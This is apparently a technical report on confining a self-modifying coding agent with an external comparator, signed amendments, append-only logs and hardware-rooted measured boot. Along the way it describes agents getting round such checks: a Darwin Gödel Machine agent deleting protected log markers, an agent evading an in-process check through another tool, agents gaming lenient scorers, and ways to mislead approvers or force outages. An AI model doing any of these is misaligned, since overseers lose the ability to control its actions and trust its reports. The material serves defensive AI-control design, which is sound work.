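| Tool configuration file | The comparator reads the file to find out which tools are in use. | Cut: the supervisor reports the tools it has actually connected. |
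| Build scripts | The build server runs them under an account that can write to shared storage. | Cut: builds run in a container with no network and no access to the check's files. |
| Dependencies | The test runner loads a library that the agent can update. | Cut: the test runner has its own copies, which only staff update. |
| Credentials | The key for publishing repairs also opens the repository that holds the record. | Cut: the agent gets a key that works only on its own branches. |
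| Requests to other agents | A helper with wider permissions edits the record when asked. | Guard: a helper that takes the agent's requests has no permission the agent lacks. |
| Disk space and network traffic | A full disk or a flood of requests stops the comparator from reporting. | Guard: the company sets quotas, and the supervisor treats silence as "outside". |

The company could avoid much of this by forbidding the agent to edit itself, but self-improvement can help a lot. Liu and colleagues raised one model's score on a set of programming exercises from 50.8% to 93.3% by evolving only the scaffold around it. To get such gains, the company has to let the agent edit the scaffold and move the call to the comparator outside the scaffold.

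### Who may write what

The principle of *least privilege*, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, gives each program and person only the permissions that their job requires. It applies to the comparator as well as the agent. The comparator needs to read the record and the measurements and to write a verdict. If it could also save each passing state as the new baseline, a run of small declines would loosen the limits without anyone approving the change.

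Kenneth Biba's data integrity model, from the 1970s, helps with the harder cases. It ranks programs and data by trustworthiness. In its strict form, a program may not write to anything ranked above it or read anything ranked below it. The ban on writing up stops the agent from changing the record. The ban on reading down keeps untrustworthy data from misleading a trusted program, and a comparator that takes the tool list from the agent's own file breaks that ban. But the same ban would also stop the comparator from measuring the agent at all, because it would have to read the adapter, the notes and the test answers, which the agent writes.

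The Clark–Wilson model, which David Clark and David Wilson drew from commercial bookkeeping in 1987, allows for this. Only certified procedures may change trusted data, and untrusted input may enter only through a procedure that converts it into a valid form or rejects it. Each permission specifies a person, a procedure and the data that the person may change with it, and a person who certifies a procedure may not run it. In the example, the hashing program and the test runner take in untrusted input and turn the agent's files and answers into values that the comparator can use, so the company has to check that both behave correctly on anything the agent might submit.

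These rules lead to the following permissions:

| Item | Who or what may write it |
| --- | --- |
| Envelope record | The amendment procedure, after approval by staff who did not build the new version |
| Comparator and measurement programs | A release procedure, after review by staff who are not responsible for the agent's output |
| Measurements | The measurement programs |
| Verdict | The comparator |
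| Running copy of the agent | The supervisor |
| Proposed scaffold, adapter and notes | The agent |

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime, built at Amazon, for agents that extend themselves, and specifies who writes each part of an agent's state. Each agent writes its own work and its own copy of its prompts. The runtime writes the log of what the agent did, and a human or a parent agent writes the *grant*, which lists the agent's permissions.

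Eisenach and colleagues also argue that someone other than the optimiser should hold the specification and the evaluation criteria. L3M's code carries mathematical proofs of some of its properties, and a change that breaks a proved property will not compile. But a change that weakens the statement of the property will compile, because the proof then has less to establish. The same reasoning applies to the limits in the envelope record.

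### Where the comparator should run

The table compares five places to put the check. Each is harder for the agent to reach and costs more than the one above it.

| Place | What can still defeat it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rule in the prompt | The model ignores the rule, or an edit removes it. | Almost none |
| A check in the agent's process | The agent's code replaces the check or takes a route without it. | Low |
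| A separate process with its own account | A flaw in the shared operating system, or an administrator's stolen credentials | A delay at each check, and a service to maintain |
| A separate machine | Administrators and credentials that both machines share | More hardware, and a network link that can fail |
| A separate organisation | Commercial pressure, or reliance on evidence that the company selects | Contracts, access to confidential systems, and slow amendments |

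A rule in the prompt affects only what the model tries to do. One Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed log markers that the developers had told it to leave alone.

A check in the agent's process has the advantage that it can inspect every step, including those that never leave the process. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) discuss Galileo Agent Control, an open-source framework that works this way. They say Galileo's own launch material describes an agent that got past an in-process check on its output by taking the same action through a different tool. Dobrin and Chmiel are promoting a rival design, but the weakness follows from where the check runs, because an agent that runs code it has written can change or avoid anything else in the same process.

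An agent that chooses when to request a decision can bypass the check, even if a separate process makes the decision. In Microsoft's Authorization Fabric, a published pattern for builders, a separate service decides whether an action is allowed, but the agent's runtime makes the request and follows the answer. Under the pattern's guidance, builders should leave no way to reach a tool without making the request. Dobrin and Chmiel object that instructing builders to do this does not guarantee it.

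For the coding agent, the comparator should at minimum run as a separate process under its own account, because a process boundary gives no protection if the agent's account can edit the comparator's files. A separate machine makes sense if the agent can run arbitrary commands on its host, since a flaw in a shared operating system would then expose both programs. A separate organisation mainly addresses the risk that the company's own staff want the agent to keep running. An outside organisation could also hold just the record while the comparator runs on the company's machines.

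### Making the comparator unavoidable

The supervisor can make the check unavoidable at start-up by controlling which files run:

1. The agent writes a proposed version to a staging area.
2. The supervisor copies it to storage that the agent cannot write to, and computes a hash of the copy.
3. The measurement programs test the copy, and the comparator compares the results with the record.
4. If the verdict is "inside", the supervisor starts that copy. If the verdict is "outside" or missing, it starts nothing new.

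The copy matters because an agent that could still edit the tested files might change them after the verdict. L3M uses the same idea for build scripts, which an agent may write but only a human may approve. The approval contains a hash of the script's exact bytes, so any later edit cancels it. L3M's developers also describe splitting a build between two agents. One writes and compiles the software but cannot run it, and the other runs the result but cannot change it. They warn that compiling carries its own risk, since build scripts and compiler plug-ins execute code during the build. The build therefore needs its own confinement.

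During the session, the supervisor also runs the 8-hour timer and decides when new notes require another sealed test. It can hold the key that publishes repairs and issue the agent a short-lived pass after each "inside" verdict. This would limit the damage from a missed path, because a version that started without the supervisor would have no pass and could not publish anything.

### The Unfireable Safety Kernel's four properties

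Dobrin and Chmiel, who work at ARYA Labs, describe a *safety kernel*, a separate program that has to authorise an agent's actions before they take effect. They derive four requirements, each of which closes a particular route around the control:

- **Process separation.** The kernel runs outside the agent's process, and the agent cannot write to its code, settings, decision logic or stored data. This prevents the agent from replacing or rewriting the control from within its own program.
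- **Enforcement on the only path.** Every consequential action has to pass through the kernel before it takes effect. This prevents the agent from declining to call the control or using a tool that the control doesn't cover.
- **Failing closed.** If the kernel is unreachable, or its answer is unreadable or has an invalid signature, the action does not go ahead. The agent also refuses to start without the kernel. This prevents a broken control from turning into permission.
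- **Externally signed evidence.** Each allowed action adds an entry to a log that outsiders can verify. The log has to carry signatures made with the operator's private key, which the kernel does not hold. If someone compromises the kernel and it starts approving everything, the log will expose the false approvals.

Four checkpoints can each independently block an agent's actions. The first is at the web server and catches requests that bypass the application. The second, in the application itself, is the main point of enforcement. The third is at each tool call, and the fourth, in the client library, blocks requests when the kernel stops responding. The build fails if any checkpoint is missing. The kinds of requests the kernel accepts are compiled into it, so an agent cannot register a new kind while the kernel is running.

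Dobrin and Chmiel trace the four properties to earlier work on access control and public certificate logs, but claim that, to their knowledge, no other shipped system has all four. The evidence so far comes from the developers' own test, in which they report that the kernel blocked all 704 attempts to rewrite its protected core. No outside team has yet attacked a live deployment.

Process separation protects the comparator and the record, enforcement on the only path protects the invocation path, and failing closed protects the response. None of these properties protects the measurements. The kernel can check whether the agent has authority to install a new adapter, but it cannot determine that the adapter scores 350 on the sealed test. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that the kernel does not yet have a formal policy for which self-modifications to permit. A self-improver would therefore still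 need the comparator, whose verdict the kernel could enforce.

The design also depends on trusting the people and machines around it. The kernel does not stop an operator who signs a malicious policy, although outsiders could detect this from the log. A scheme that requires approval from several people exists only as a prototype. The developers' test assumed that the agent could not read the operator's signing key or change the settings of a helper program that stores the adjustable rules. The key and write access to those settings belong in the inventory of credentials and write paths, and a company that adopts the kernel would have to check both in its own deployment.

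Whether every action must pass through the kernel also depends on the deployment. The build-time check can confirm that the four known checkpoints are present, but it cannot find a path that nobody listed. If a software package on the agent's machine holds its own password for the production database, an action that uses this password may bypass the kernel. Dobrin and Chmiel's criticism of Microsoft's pattern therefore applies partly to their own system, although theirs has more ways of detecting a mistake. They call the kernel necessary but not sufficient for self-modifying systems, because the policy might change through a route that the kernel does not monitor.

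### Drawing the line by file, by review or by authority

Three other designs from 2026 let an agent rewrite much of itself and protect the rest in different ways.

The research agent in *Infinity Machine* can edit its prompts, tools, skills, memory and the procedure by which it proposes changes, but not the scorers, the hidden test data, the budget or the rules for accepting changes. A proposed change may touch at most 12 files, and a fixed kernel rejects it if a single byte of a protected file differs. The agent's sandboxes contain neither the protected files nor any credentials. A change that passes the kernel's check must then perform about as well as the current version on two sets of tasks, at no more than 1.5 times the cost. A human reviews unusually large gains.

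This rule is simple to enforce and audit, but the agent has hardly tested it. Only one change that the system derived for itself reached the acceptance test, and the kernel rejected it for doubling the cost. Agents put much more pressure on the scorers and exploited lenient ones four times. One task was to produce the smallest neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. An agent moved four of the network's five parameters into the program as constants, so the scorer counted only one. Protecting the files could not have helped, because the agents only had to submit misleading answers.

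The boundary is also less clear in the system's autonomous mode, where an agent writes the scorer for a new task. In one run, the agent entered the score range backwards, so an answer better than the known record would have scored 0.364, below the record's 0.455. The kernel tested the scorer on known cases, another agent tried to exploit it, and a third re-checked the final answer, but none of these checks caught the reversal. They tested whether the scorer accepted valid answers and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked better answers higher, so the system certified what Clark and Wilson would call a faulty procedure.

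Ouroboros uses review to decide which changes to allow. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own core code. A launcher and supervisor outside the editable code handle start-up and emergency stops, and the agent's ordinary tools cannot raise its spending limit. The owner chooses one of three modes:

- *light*, which blocks all edits to the agent's own code
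- *advanced*, which allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent
- *pro*, which allows edits to protected files as well, subject to review.

Before a change takes effect, the system computes a fingerprint of it, has a panel of language models review it, and then computes the fingerprint again to check that the change wasn't altered during the review. One deployment, called Hope, ran for 161 days and made 1,085 changes to itself. Its reviewers blocked 63.5% of recent attempts, but this figure doesn't measure how many harmful changes they missed.

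Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may share the agent's blind spots, and that a cheaper setting omits the review of the whole codebase. A further weakness is that the review logic is in the same repository that the agent edits. In pro mode, an approved edit could change how the system reviews the next one, so a single mistaken approval could weaken all later reviews. Review may be adequate for the scaffold, where a bad change still has to pass the sealed test, but it is weak as the only protection for the comparator, because a bad change there could remove the test that would have caught it.

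L3M limits the agent's authority instead of its code. When an agent starts, the runtime creates a token for each permission in its grant, such as access to one directory or to certain websites. Every operation that affects files, the network or other programs needs the matching token. An agent may write itself new tools. Each tool must declare which kinds of access it uses, and it can use only tokens the agent already holds. The coding agent could therefore write a thirteenth tool without gaining any new access. The agent would still be outside its envelope, because the record lists 12 tools, so a limit on authority does not replace the tool list.

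Eisenach and colleagues proved properties of many individual checks, but they argue, without proof, that the checks together confine the agent. The protection also depends on withholding the broadest permission, called *wild*, which includes a command shell with no sandbox. An agent with that permission could edit its own grant with one command, and only a review of that command could stop it.

Withholding the shell reduces the number of tasks L3M can solve, at least for now. Its developers tested it on 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. With a shell and no review, L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks in at least one attempt. Without a shell, when every tool was either reversible or limited by a token, it solved 27.0%. An existing coding agent with all its permission checks switched off solved 59.5%. The developers had not yet tuned L3M, so these gaps may shrink, but they roughly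 indicate how much an operator would gain by relaxing the limits.

The three approaches can work together. In the example, the record, comparator and measurement programs could be protected from all edits, as in the Infinity Machine. The scaffold could change after review, as in Ouroboros, and any new tool could inherit the agent's existing permissions, as in L3M.

### What failing closed costs

When a check fails closed, a fault in the check stops the agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the comparator is reachable 99.5% of the time. In a 30-day month of continuous work, the agent would lose 3.6 hours, or about 22 repairs at the earlier rate of 50 per 8-hour session.

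A second comparator would help, but the gain depends on how the company combines the two verdicts. If either one can authorise the agent to run and they fail independently, both are down at once for only about a minute a month, but an agent trying to escape the check has to defeat only one. If both must agree, the agent has to defeat both, but the outages double to about 7 hours a month.

An outage can also be deliberate. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that someone could flood their kernel with requests, and that failing closed would then stop the agent's work without letting anything through. They leave such outages to the operator and have not yet measured how much traffic the kernel can handle before it starts refusing requests. They also want to test whether an agent could bypass the kernel by using an overload to make it appear reachable when it is not.

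Outages create pressure for exceptions. Staff notice every repair that a halt delays, but they rarely learn what would have happened without the halt. After a few false alarms, someone may well propose a switch that skips the check for urgent work, or a list of changes exempt from it.

Designs often include such switches. L3M can run with review turned off. In an unattended session, it rejects disputed actions by default, but the operator can have it approve them instead. In the Unfireable Safety Kernel, an empty list of rules for a path allows everything on that path, so the kernel treats setting an empty list as a privileged operation. Each of these settings can defeat the check without changing the comparator's code, so it belongs in the inventory, along with the names of everyone who can alter it.

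The company can reduce the pressure by making halts less disruptive. When the comparator is down, the supervisor could let the agent keep reading code and drafting repairs but withhold the pass it needs to publish them. For longer outages, staff could have an override that starts the last validated version from protected storage, with the notes and tools it had when it passed. The supervisor can confirm that version by its hash without the comparator. An override that starts the version the agent wrote most recently would restore service just as quickly, but the agent could then escape the check by causing an outage.

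## Changing the record when the system legitimately changes

A self-improver could not work for long under a record that nobody could change, though such a record would be the easiest to protect. The comparator would halt the coding agent if it moved to better base weights, because the hash would no longer match, or if it gained a thirteenth tool, because it would exceed the tool list. The halt would come however well the new version behaved, so the company would have to give up either the improvements or the check.

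*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes the same difficulty with the permissions users grant to agents. A narrow grant that never changes eventually stops a useful agent from finishing its work, or leads to so many confirmation requests that users tire of them. A broad grant passes authority on to later versions of the agent that the user never evaluated.

The company therefore needs a way to amend the record, and the amendment procedure is a natural target for interference. Permissions can stop the agent from writing to the record directly, but the amendment procedure must be able to write to it. If a misleading proposal is approved, the record will contain looser limits with valid signatures and complete paperwork, and a comparator that works correctly will enforce them. This can happen without anyone intending it if the agent keeps the changes that win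 approval, because it will come to favour proposals that persuade reviewers, whether or not they are accurate.

### Which changes need an amendment

Razzhigaev and colleagues' agent, Hope, changed itself nearly seven times a day. People who had to approve all these changes would probably soon stop reading them.

Zhang and Zhang avoid this by fixing two limits when the user issues a grant. A *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change that the grant survives, and any other kind suspends it. An *effect ceiling*, B, is the most that the agent may ever do under the grant. At time t the runtime can propose a set of active permissions, P_prop, but the agent receives only

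P_t = P_prop ∩ B

Good test results can justify giving the agent more of B, but only a new grant from the user can replace B. The agent often produces those results itself, so if they could raise the ceiling, the agent would be helping to set its own limits.

In the same way, the company can list in advance the changes that need no amendment, such as new notes or a retrained adapter that passes the comparator. Any change that loosens an entry in the record needs an amendment. A change of task can also need one, even when every file stays the same. If the company moves the coding agent from testing repairs to releasing them to customers, the agent's mistakes will have worse consequences. The example record has no entry for the kind of task, so the comparator would still report "inside".

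### The amendment procedure

Suppose the agent has written a thirteenth tool, which changes the structure of customers' databases. The amendment takes seven steps:

1. Staff freeze the candidate, which is the exact version they may approve.
2. They validate it afresh.
3. A program outside the agent's reach drafts the amendment.
4. People whom the agent does not direct approve or reject it.
5. The approvers sign it.
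6. A log service adds it to a permanent log.
7. The supervisor starts the new version and retires the old one.

Freezing has to cover everything that can affect behaviour, including weights, scaffold, notes, tool code and settings. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes agents that improve their own components. Its system archives the exact bytes of each candidate under an identifier that can't be reused for other content. But it also allows provisional use of a candidate before anyone has tested how it functions, which would defeat the purpose of a validated envelope.

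The 400 sealed items date from when the agent had 12 tools, so they don't show how it behaves with the new one. Staff write 40 more, in which the tool would let the agent change data it has no permission to change. Suppose the candidate passes 384 of the old items and 33 of the new ones. Its overall rate is 417 out of 440, or 94.8%, which is just above the 94% alarm threshold, but its rate on the new items is 82.5%. Staff should report the two sets separately, and here they should reject the candidate.

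What they tell the agent about the rejection matters too. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which research agents whose explicit objective was to evade review adapted to detailed feedback without any change to their weights. Returning only the decision gives an agent less information to adapt to, but it also slows honest repairs.

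Suppose a repaired candidate then passes 385 of the old items and 39 of the new ones. The draft amendment should add the tool and set a limit for the new items, but leave the alarm for the old items at 376. If it reset the baseline from 388 to 385 and kept the margin of 12, the alarm would fall to 373, and repeated amendments of this kind could lower it much further.

The agent may suggest an amendment. Pu and colleagues accept that a candidate may even propose a new safeguard, if it is not the safeguard's sole approver. But a second approver adds little if the candidate controls that approver. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a failure in which certifiers with different names approve a candidate that controls them all. The paper's protocol traces each certifier to whoever ultimately controls it and rejects any certifier under the same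 control as the candidate. An engineer whose work queue the agent sets would likewise be a poor choice of approver.

If the supervisor starts the new version and stops the old one in separate steps, a crash in between can leave both with authority to act. Zhu and Wang combine both steps in a single database transaction, so that only one version ever has authority. Their prototype passed all 16 crash tests, but it does not verify signatures, which a real deployment would have to do. They also treat a rollback as a new version that needs fresh evidence and approval, even if its files match an earlier version exactly. Otherwise, restoring old files could bring back permissions that the company had withdrawn. Someone could also restore an old record, which a hardware counter can prevent.

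Even after all seven steps, the running version can drift from the approved one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests binding an agent's credentials to a hash of its current prompt, model, tool list and memory, so that changing any of these cancels the credentials. The supervisor's short-lived publishing pass could carry such a hash. If the hash included memory, every new note would cancel the pass, so the company might leave notes out of the hash and rely on repeated sealed tests to cover them.

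### What the approvers need to see

The company gives signing keys to five people and requires three signatures. Since any three are enough, every key holder has to see all the evidence. If each looked only at their own speciality, three of them could approve the database tool without anyone checking its permissions.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What an approver can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
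| The result of every test item, with transcripts | The test runner, using items and graders from staff who do not develop the agent | Whether a good total hides a weakness |
| The tool's code and permissions, and the updated inventory of write paths | Security staff, working from the frozen copy | Whether the tool opens a path to the check |
| Every difference between the old and new records | A comparison program that the agent cannot write to | Whether the amendment changes anything beyond its stated purpose |
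| The hash of the frozen candidate | The supervisor | Whether the tested version is the one that will run |
| A list of effects that nobody could undo | Operations staff | Whether the tool needs a spending limit or prior authorisation for each use |
| The reasons for the change | The agent or its developers | Whether the change is worth having |

The agent's own account belongs only in the last row, and that account is not evidence of safety. Pu and colleagues warn that research agents can control the experiments, the scoring and the report, which leaves reviewers to judge an account the agent wrote. Some of the exploits they cite survived review by a panel with entirely different members.

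Approvers need the raw results as well as someone's verdict on them. *AgentEvolver* stores observations separately from the evaluator's judgement so that later reviewers can reassess the comparison. It also rejects a passing report that contains no passing cases, because a run that tested nothing has no failures and could otherwise count as a pass.

### Signatures and key custody

A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. Software combines the private key with a hash of a document to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the document. If a single character of the document changes, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this document, but not that the person read it.

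The signed amendment should contain the hash of the frozen candidate and the hash of the record it replaces. Without the second hash, if the company later withdrew the database tool, anyone could restore it by resubmitting the original amendment, whose signatures would still be valid.

Each key holder keeps their private key on a hardware token, which can sign without releasing the key. Like Dobrin and Chmiel's safety kernel, the company's supervisor needs only the public keys, so an intruder who copied everything on it could not sign an amendment.

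If the agent could edit the supervisor's list of public keys, it could add its own, so changing the list should also require three signatures. A simple token signs whatever hash the attached computer sends it, even if the computer's screen shows a different amendment, so key holders should sign on machines that the agent cannot reach.

When a key holder leaves, three of the others sign an entry that cancels the departing person's key from a stated date. Earlier signatures stay valid as long as the company can prove they were made before that date, which requires a trustworthy log.

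### Append-only logs

Signatures can show that an amendment is genuine, but not that another one is missing. An ordinary log file is little help if the agent can write to it. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites audits of commercial coding agents which found that the agents could change or delete their own local logs.

A *Merkle log* makes such changes detectable. The log service hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the *root*, remains. Changing or deleting any entry changes the root. The service signs each new root and sends copies to people outside its control.

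Suppose a log has eight entries and an auditor wants proof that it contains entry 3. The auditor hashes entry 3 and receives three other hashes: the one for entry 4, the joint one for entries 1 and 2, and the joint one for entries 5 to 8. Combining all four in order should produce the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with the widely used hash function SHA-256.

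A similar proof shows that last week's log is the unchanged beginning of today's. But a dishonest service could still keep two logs and show one to staff and the other to auditors. Staff and auditors can detect this only if they compare the roots they received.

The supervisor should require proof that an amendment is in the log before loading the new record, so that an unlogged amendment has no effect. The log should also include rejected amendments, because a long run of rejections may mean that the agent is searching for a proposal that will pass.

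### Threshold approval

Suppose each of the five key holders has a 2% chance of signing a bad amendment, through error or a stolen key, and that they fail independently. The chance that three or more fail is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.000078

or about 0.008%. The number 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five, and 5 is the number of ways to choose four.

Requiring all five signatures would make a wrongful approval even less likely, but it would also delay good amendments. If each holder is unavailable 2% of the time, at least one of the five will be missing for 9.6% of amendments. If three signatures are enough, absences will delay only about 0.008% of amendments.

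The 0.008% figure applies to each bad amendment separately. If the agent submitted 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one got through would be about 7.5%, so the company should limit how often the agent can propose amendments.

These figures assume that the holders fail independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on summaries written by the same AI, and that 2% of bad amendments come with a summary misleading enough to convince anyone who reads it. Each holder still fails 2% of the time, but all five now fail together, so the three-signature rule also fails 2% of the time, about 260 times the original figure and no better than a single approver. Even if misleading summaries cause only a tenth of each holder's failures, the rule fails about 0.21% of the time, more than 25 times the original figure.

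Adding more holders would not help, because they would read the same summary. Zhu and Wang's test of independence would not catch the problem either, since it checks who controls each approver, not where the approver's information came from. The risk is probably greatest if the summariser is an earlier version of the agent, because a fault that both versions share could cause the bad behaviour and keep it out of the summary.

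Holders can restore some independence by reading part of the raw evidence. Suppose 20 of the 440 test transcripts show a problem that the summary omits. If each holder reads ten transcripts, chosen at random and without overlap, there is a more than 90% chance that at least one of them sees the problem. Each holder alone has a less than 40% chance, so one person's objection has to be enough to stop the amendment.

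### Changing the comparator itself

The comparator will need changes too, for instance to fix a bug or add a new measurement. If the agent and the comparator change together, a better result could mean the agent has improved or the comparator has become more lenient. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes these explanations by rescoring saved versions of a system with each version of the evaluator, under identical conditions. Pu and colleagues recommend adding a protected reference so that staff can tell which version of the evaluator is right when they disagree.

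The company might assemble 200 frozen candidates, including sound versions, versions with known faults, versions close to each limit, and cases with missing or unreadable measurements. To produce reference verdicts, staff examine each candidate directly and decide whether it belongs inside or outside the validated envelope. They store these verdicts where neither the agent nor the new comparator's developers can change them. They then run both comparators on all 200 candidates and investigate every difference.

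| Old comparator | New comparator | Reference | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside | Inside | Outside | The new comparator has opened a gap. |
| Outside | Inside | Inside | The new comparator has removed a false alarm. |
| Inside | Outside | Outside | The old comparator had a gap, and the company should check what it let through. |
| Inside | Outside | Inside | The new comparator has introduced a false alarm. |
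| Inside | Inside | Outside | Both comparators have the same gap. |
| Outside | Outside | Inside | Both comparators raise the same false alarm. |

A total score could hide the most serious of these. Suppose the old comparator agrees with the reference on 190 candidates and the new one on 194, because it corrects seven errors and introduces three. If the seven were false alarms and the three are faulty versions that it now reports as "inside", the new comparator is less safe even though it is more accurate overall.

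Dobrin and Chmiel ran a comparison of this kind when they rewrote their kernel in another programming language. They sent 1,000 requests to both versions, with the clock and random values fixed, and the signed outputs matched byte for byte. Both versions also rejected 17 kinds of attack in the same way. After deployment, they began replaying a full set of tests against the live system every day. The first run found nine differences that an earlier, sampled test had missed, including some in the decisions. This suggests that the company should run the old comparator beside the new one for a while and let the agent work only when both output "inside", although the second comparator adds to the outages.

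Dobrin and Chmiel wanted identical behaviour, so any difference was a fault in either the new version or the tests. A deliberate change of standard is harder to judge. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that if new criteria change which answers count as correct, a comparison needs either a common standard or an explicit translation from the old criteria to the new. Suppose any refusal of a harmful request used to pass the sealed test, but now the agent must also alert staff. A fall from 388 passes to 370 might then be due only to the extra requirement. Staff can check by scoring the same answers under both rules.

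The reference also needs updating. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* notes that a fixed reference may miss new kinds of failure and recommends keeping earlier references when adding new ones. So the company should add new candidates to the 200 and keep the old ones.

### When tighter rules make approvals stale

Tightening a limit requires care, as loosening one does, because it can invalidate approvals that the company has already given. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with programs that check permissions before an agent acts. Language models repeatedly rewrote the programs to make them more efficient. One rewrite stored the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when the version number of the agent's access token changed. This was correct under the original rules, and the program passed every test.

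The experimenters then introduced permissions that depended on someone else's permission. When that other person lost access, the token's version number stayed the same, so the program kept acting on a permission that no longer existed. In 22 of 48 runs, selection by stored scores kept an unsafe program until the end, although the archive in each of those runs contained a correct alternative. All 22 runs came from one of the two models tested, so the rate may differ a lot between models. When the experimenters selected programs by current test results instead, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed the updated tests. Six of those programs still acted without permission in separate tests that combined events in new ways.

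Which versions the company retests also matters. In another set of 72 runs, retesting only the versions used as starting points for new edits left 22 unsafe programs in use. Retesting the versions selected to run left none, as measured by the main tests. The company should therefore first retest the version that is running now.

The most recently approved version may not be a safe one to fall back on. Zhang and colleagues found that some programs that had most recently passed the old tests failed the new ones, while the original, unoptimised programs stayed correct. They also found that rejecting bad replacements does not end unsafe behaviour if the system keeps a current version that also fails. In all 14 cases where the current program and both proposed replacements failed, restoring the original program removed the failure.

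Shah and Kathrotia likewise recommend retesting archived versions whenever safety rules change. The company can enforce this by numbering each edition of its rules and storing the number with every approval. The supervisor then treats an approval under an earlier edition as missing. The tests must include items for the new rule, because the old items don't check compliance with it. Retesting an archive of 60 versions on 440 items each would take 26,400 item runs, so staff could begin with the running version and one fallback, and test the others only before use. If neither of the first two passes, the supervisor starts no version until one does.

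## Anchoring the checks in hardware

The supervisor checks the signatures on each amendment, the edition of the rules, and the hash of every version it starts. But the supervisor is itself a program running on an operating system, which depends on *firmware*, the built-in code that starts the machine. If the coding agent found a flaw that let it alter any of these layers, the altered software could skip the checks and report that they had all passed. A second program that watched the supervisor would have the same weakness, because it would also need an operating system. The chain of checks therefore has to start from something that software on the machine cannot rewrite, usually hardware.

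### Roots of trust

A *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) is a security component, often a separate chip, that stores keys and keeps a record of the software a computer has started. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, specifies how it works in the *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019). The group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest edition.

The rest of the computer can affect a TPM only through a fixed set of commands. An agent that took over the operating system could send those commands, but it could not overwrite the TPM's memory or read out its private keys.

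The specification requires three roots of trust:

- The *root of trust for measurement* starts the chain. It is usually the processor, running the first instructions after a reset.
- The *root of trust for storage* is the TPM's protected memory, which holds the measurements.
- The *root of trust for reporting* is the part of the TPM that signs statements about what this memory contains.

The Trusted Computing Group says that users have to trust these parts because nobody can detect when they misbehave. A company can at least learn how they were built from certificates in which the makers of the TPM and the computer vouch for the design and correct installation. The company's trusted computing base therefore includes both makers.

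Since the first instructions are firmware, the firmware itself needs protection. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US standards institute NIST as SP 800-193, describes mechanisms to protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover from them quickly. Samsung Knox's *NIST requirements*, a manufacturer's summary, explains that recovery needs a trusted component that can detect corruption and restore the firmware. The summary also lists settings and stored policies among the things to protect. If the agent turned off signature checking in the firmware's settings, the firmware's code would be unchanged, so checking the code alone would not detect it.

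### Measured boot

*Measured boot* records which software a computer starts. As Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, each piece of code measures the next one before running it, where "measures" means "hashes". Suppose the company puts the comparator and the supervisor in one file on a dedicated machine. The machine starts in four steps:

1. A reset returns the TPM's registers to a known value, and the processor runs the first firmware instructions.
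2. The firmware hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), sends the hash to the TPM, and then runs the bootloader.
3. The bootloader does the same with the operating system.
4. The operating system does the same with the comparator file.

The TPM stores the result in a *platform configuration register*, or PCR. No command writes a chosen value to this register. Apart from a reset, software can only *extend* it:

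PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order.

For example, a toy hash function could join the register's value to a three-digit measurement, divide the result by 997, and keep the remainder. The register starts at 0, and the approved bootloader, operating system and comparator have measurements of 412, 835 and 266. The first extension gives 412. The second joins 412 and 835 to make 412,835, which leaves a remainder of 77. The third joins 77 and 266 to make 77,266, which leaves 497.

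| What has changed | After the bootloader | After the operating system | After the comparator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 412 | 77 | 497 |
| The comparator now measures 618. | 412 | 77 | 849 |
| The operating system now measures 530, and it reports 266 for whatever comparator it loads. | 412 | 769 | 579 |

A changed comparator cannot hide its own measurement, because the operating system sent that measurement before the comparator ran. In the last row, the changed operating system reports a false measurement for the comparator, but the bootloader has already recorded the change to the operating system.

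With the toy function, an attacker could restore the register to 497 by extending 849 with a made-up measurement of 941. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding a measurement that works would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, and nobody knows a practical shortcut.

The register alone does not show which program changed, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. This log can sit in ordinary storage because anyone can check it by repeating the extensions in order. If someone has edited the log, the result will not match the register.

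Measured boot covers software only as it loads. If the agent later exploits a flaw and alters the comparator in memory, the register still reads 497. Frequent restarts would limit how long such a change could last. Some processors can also begin a new chain of measurements without a restart, and the company could do this before each 8-hour session.

### Secure boot

Measured boot lets any software run. In the Trusted Computing Group's design, a computer may enter any state, including an insecure one, but it has to report that state accurately. With *secure boot*, each stage checks the next stage's digital signature and runs that stage only if the signature is valid.

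If someone replaces the comparator with an unsigned program that always reports "inside", secure boot won't start it. Measured boot will start it and record the value 849, but this has no effect until someone compares it with the approved value. If someone instead installs last year's comparator, which has a known bug and a genuine signature, secure boot will start it unless the company has revoked that release. Measured boot will also start it, but the value in the register won't match the current version's.

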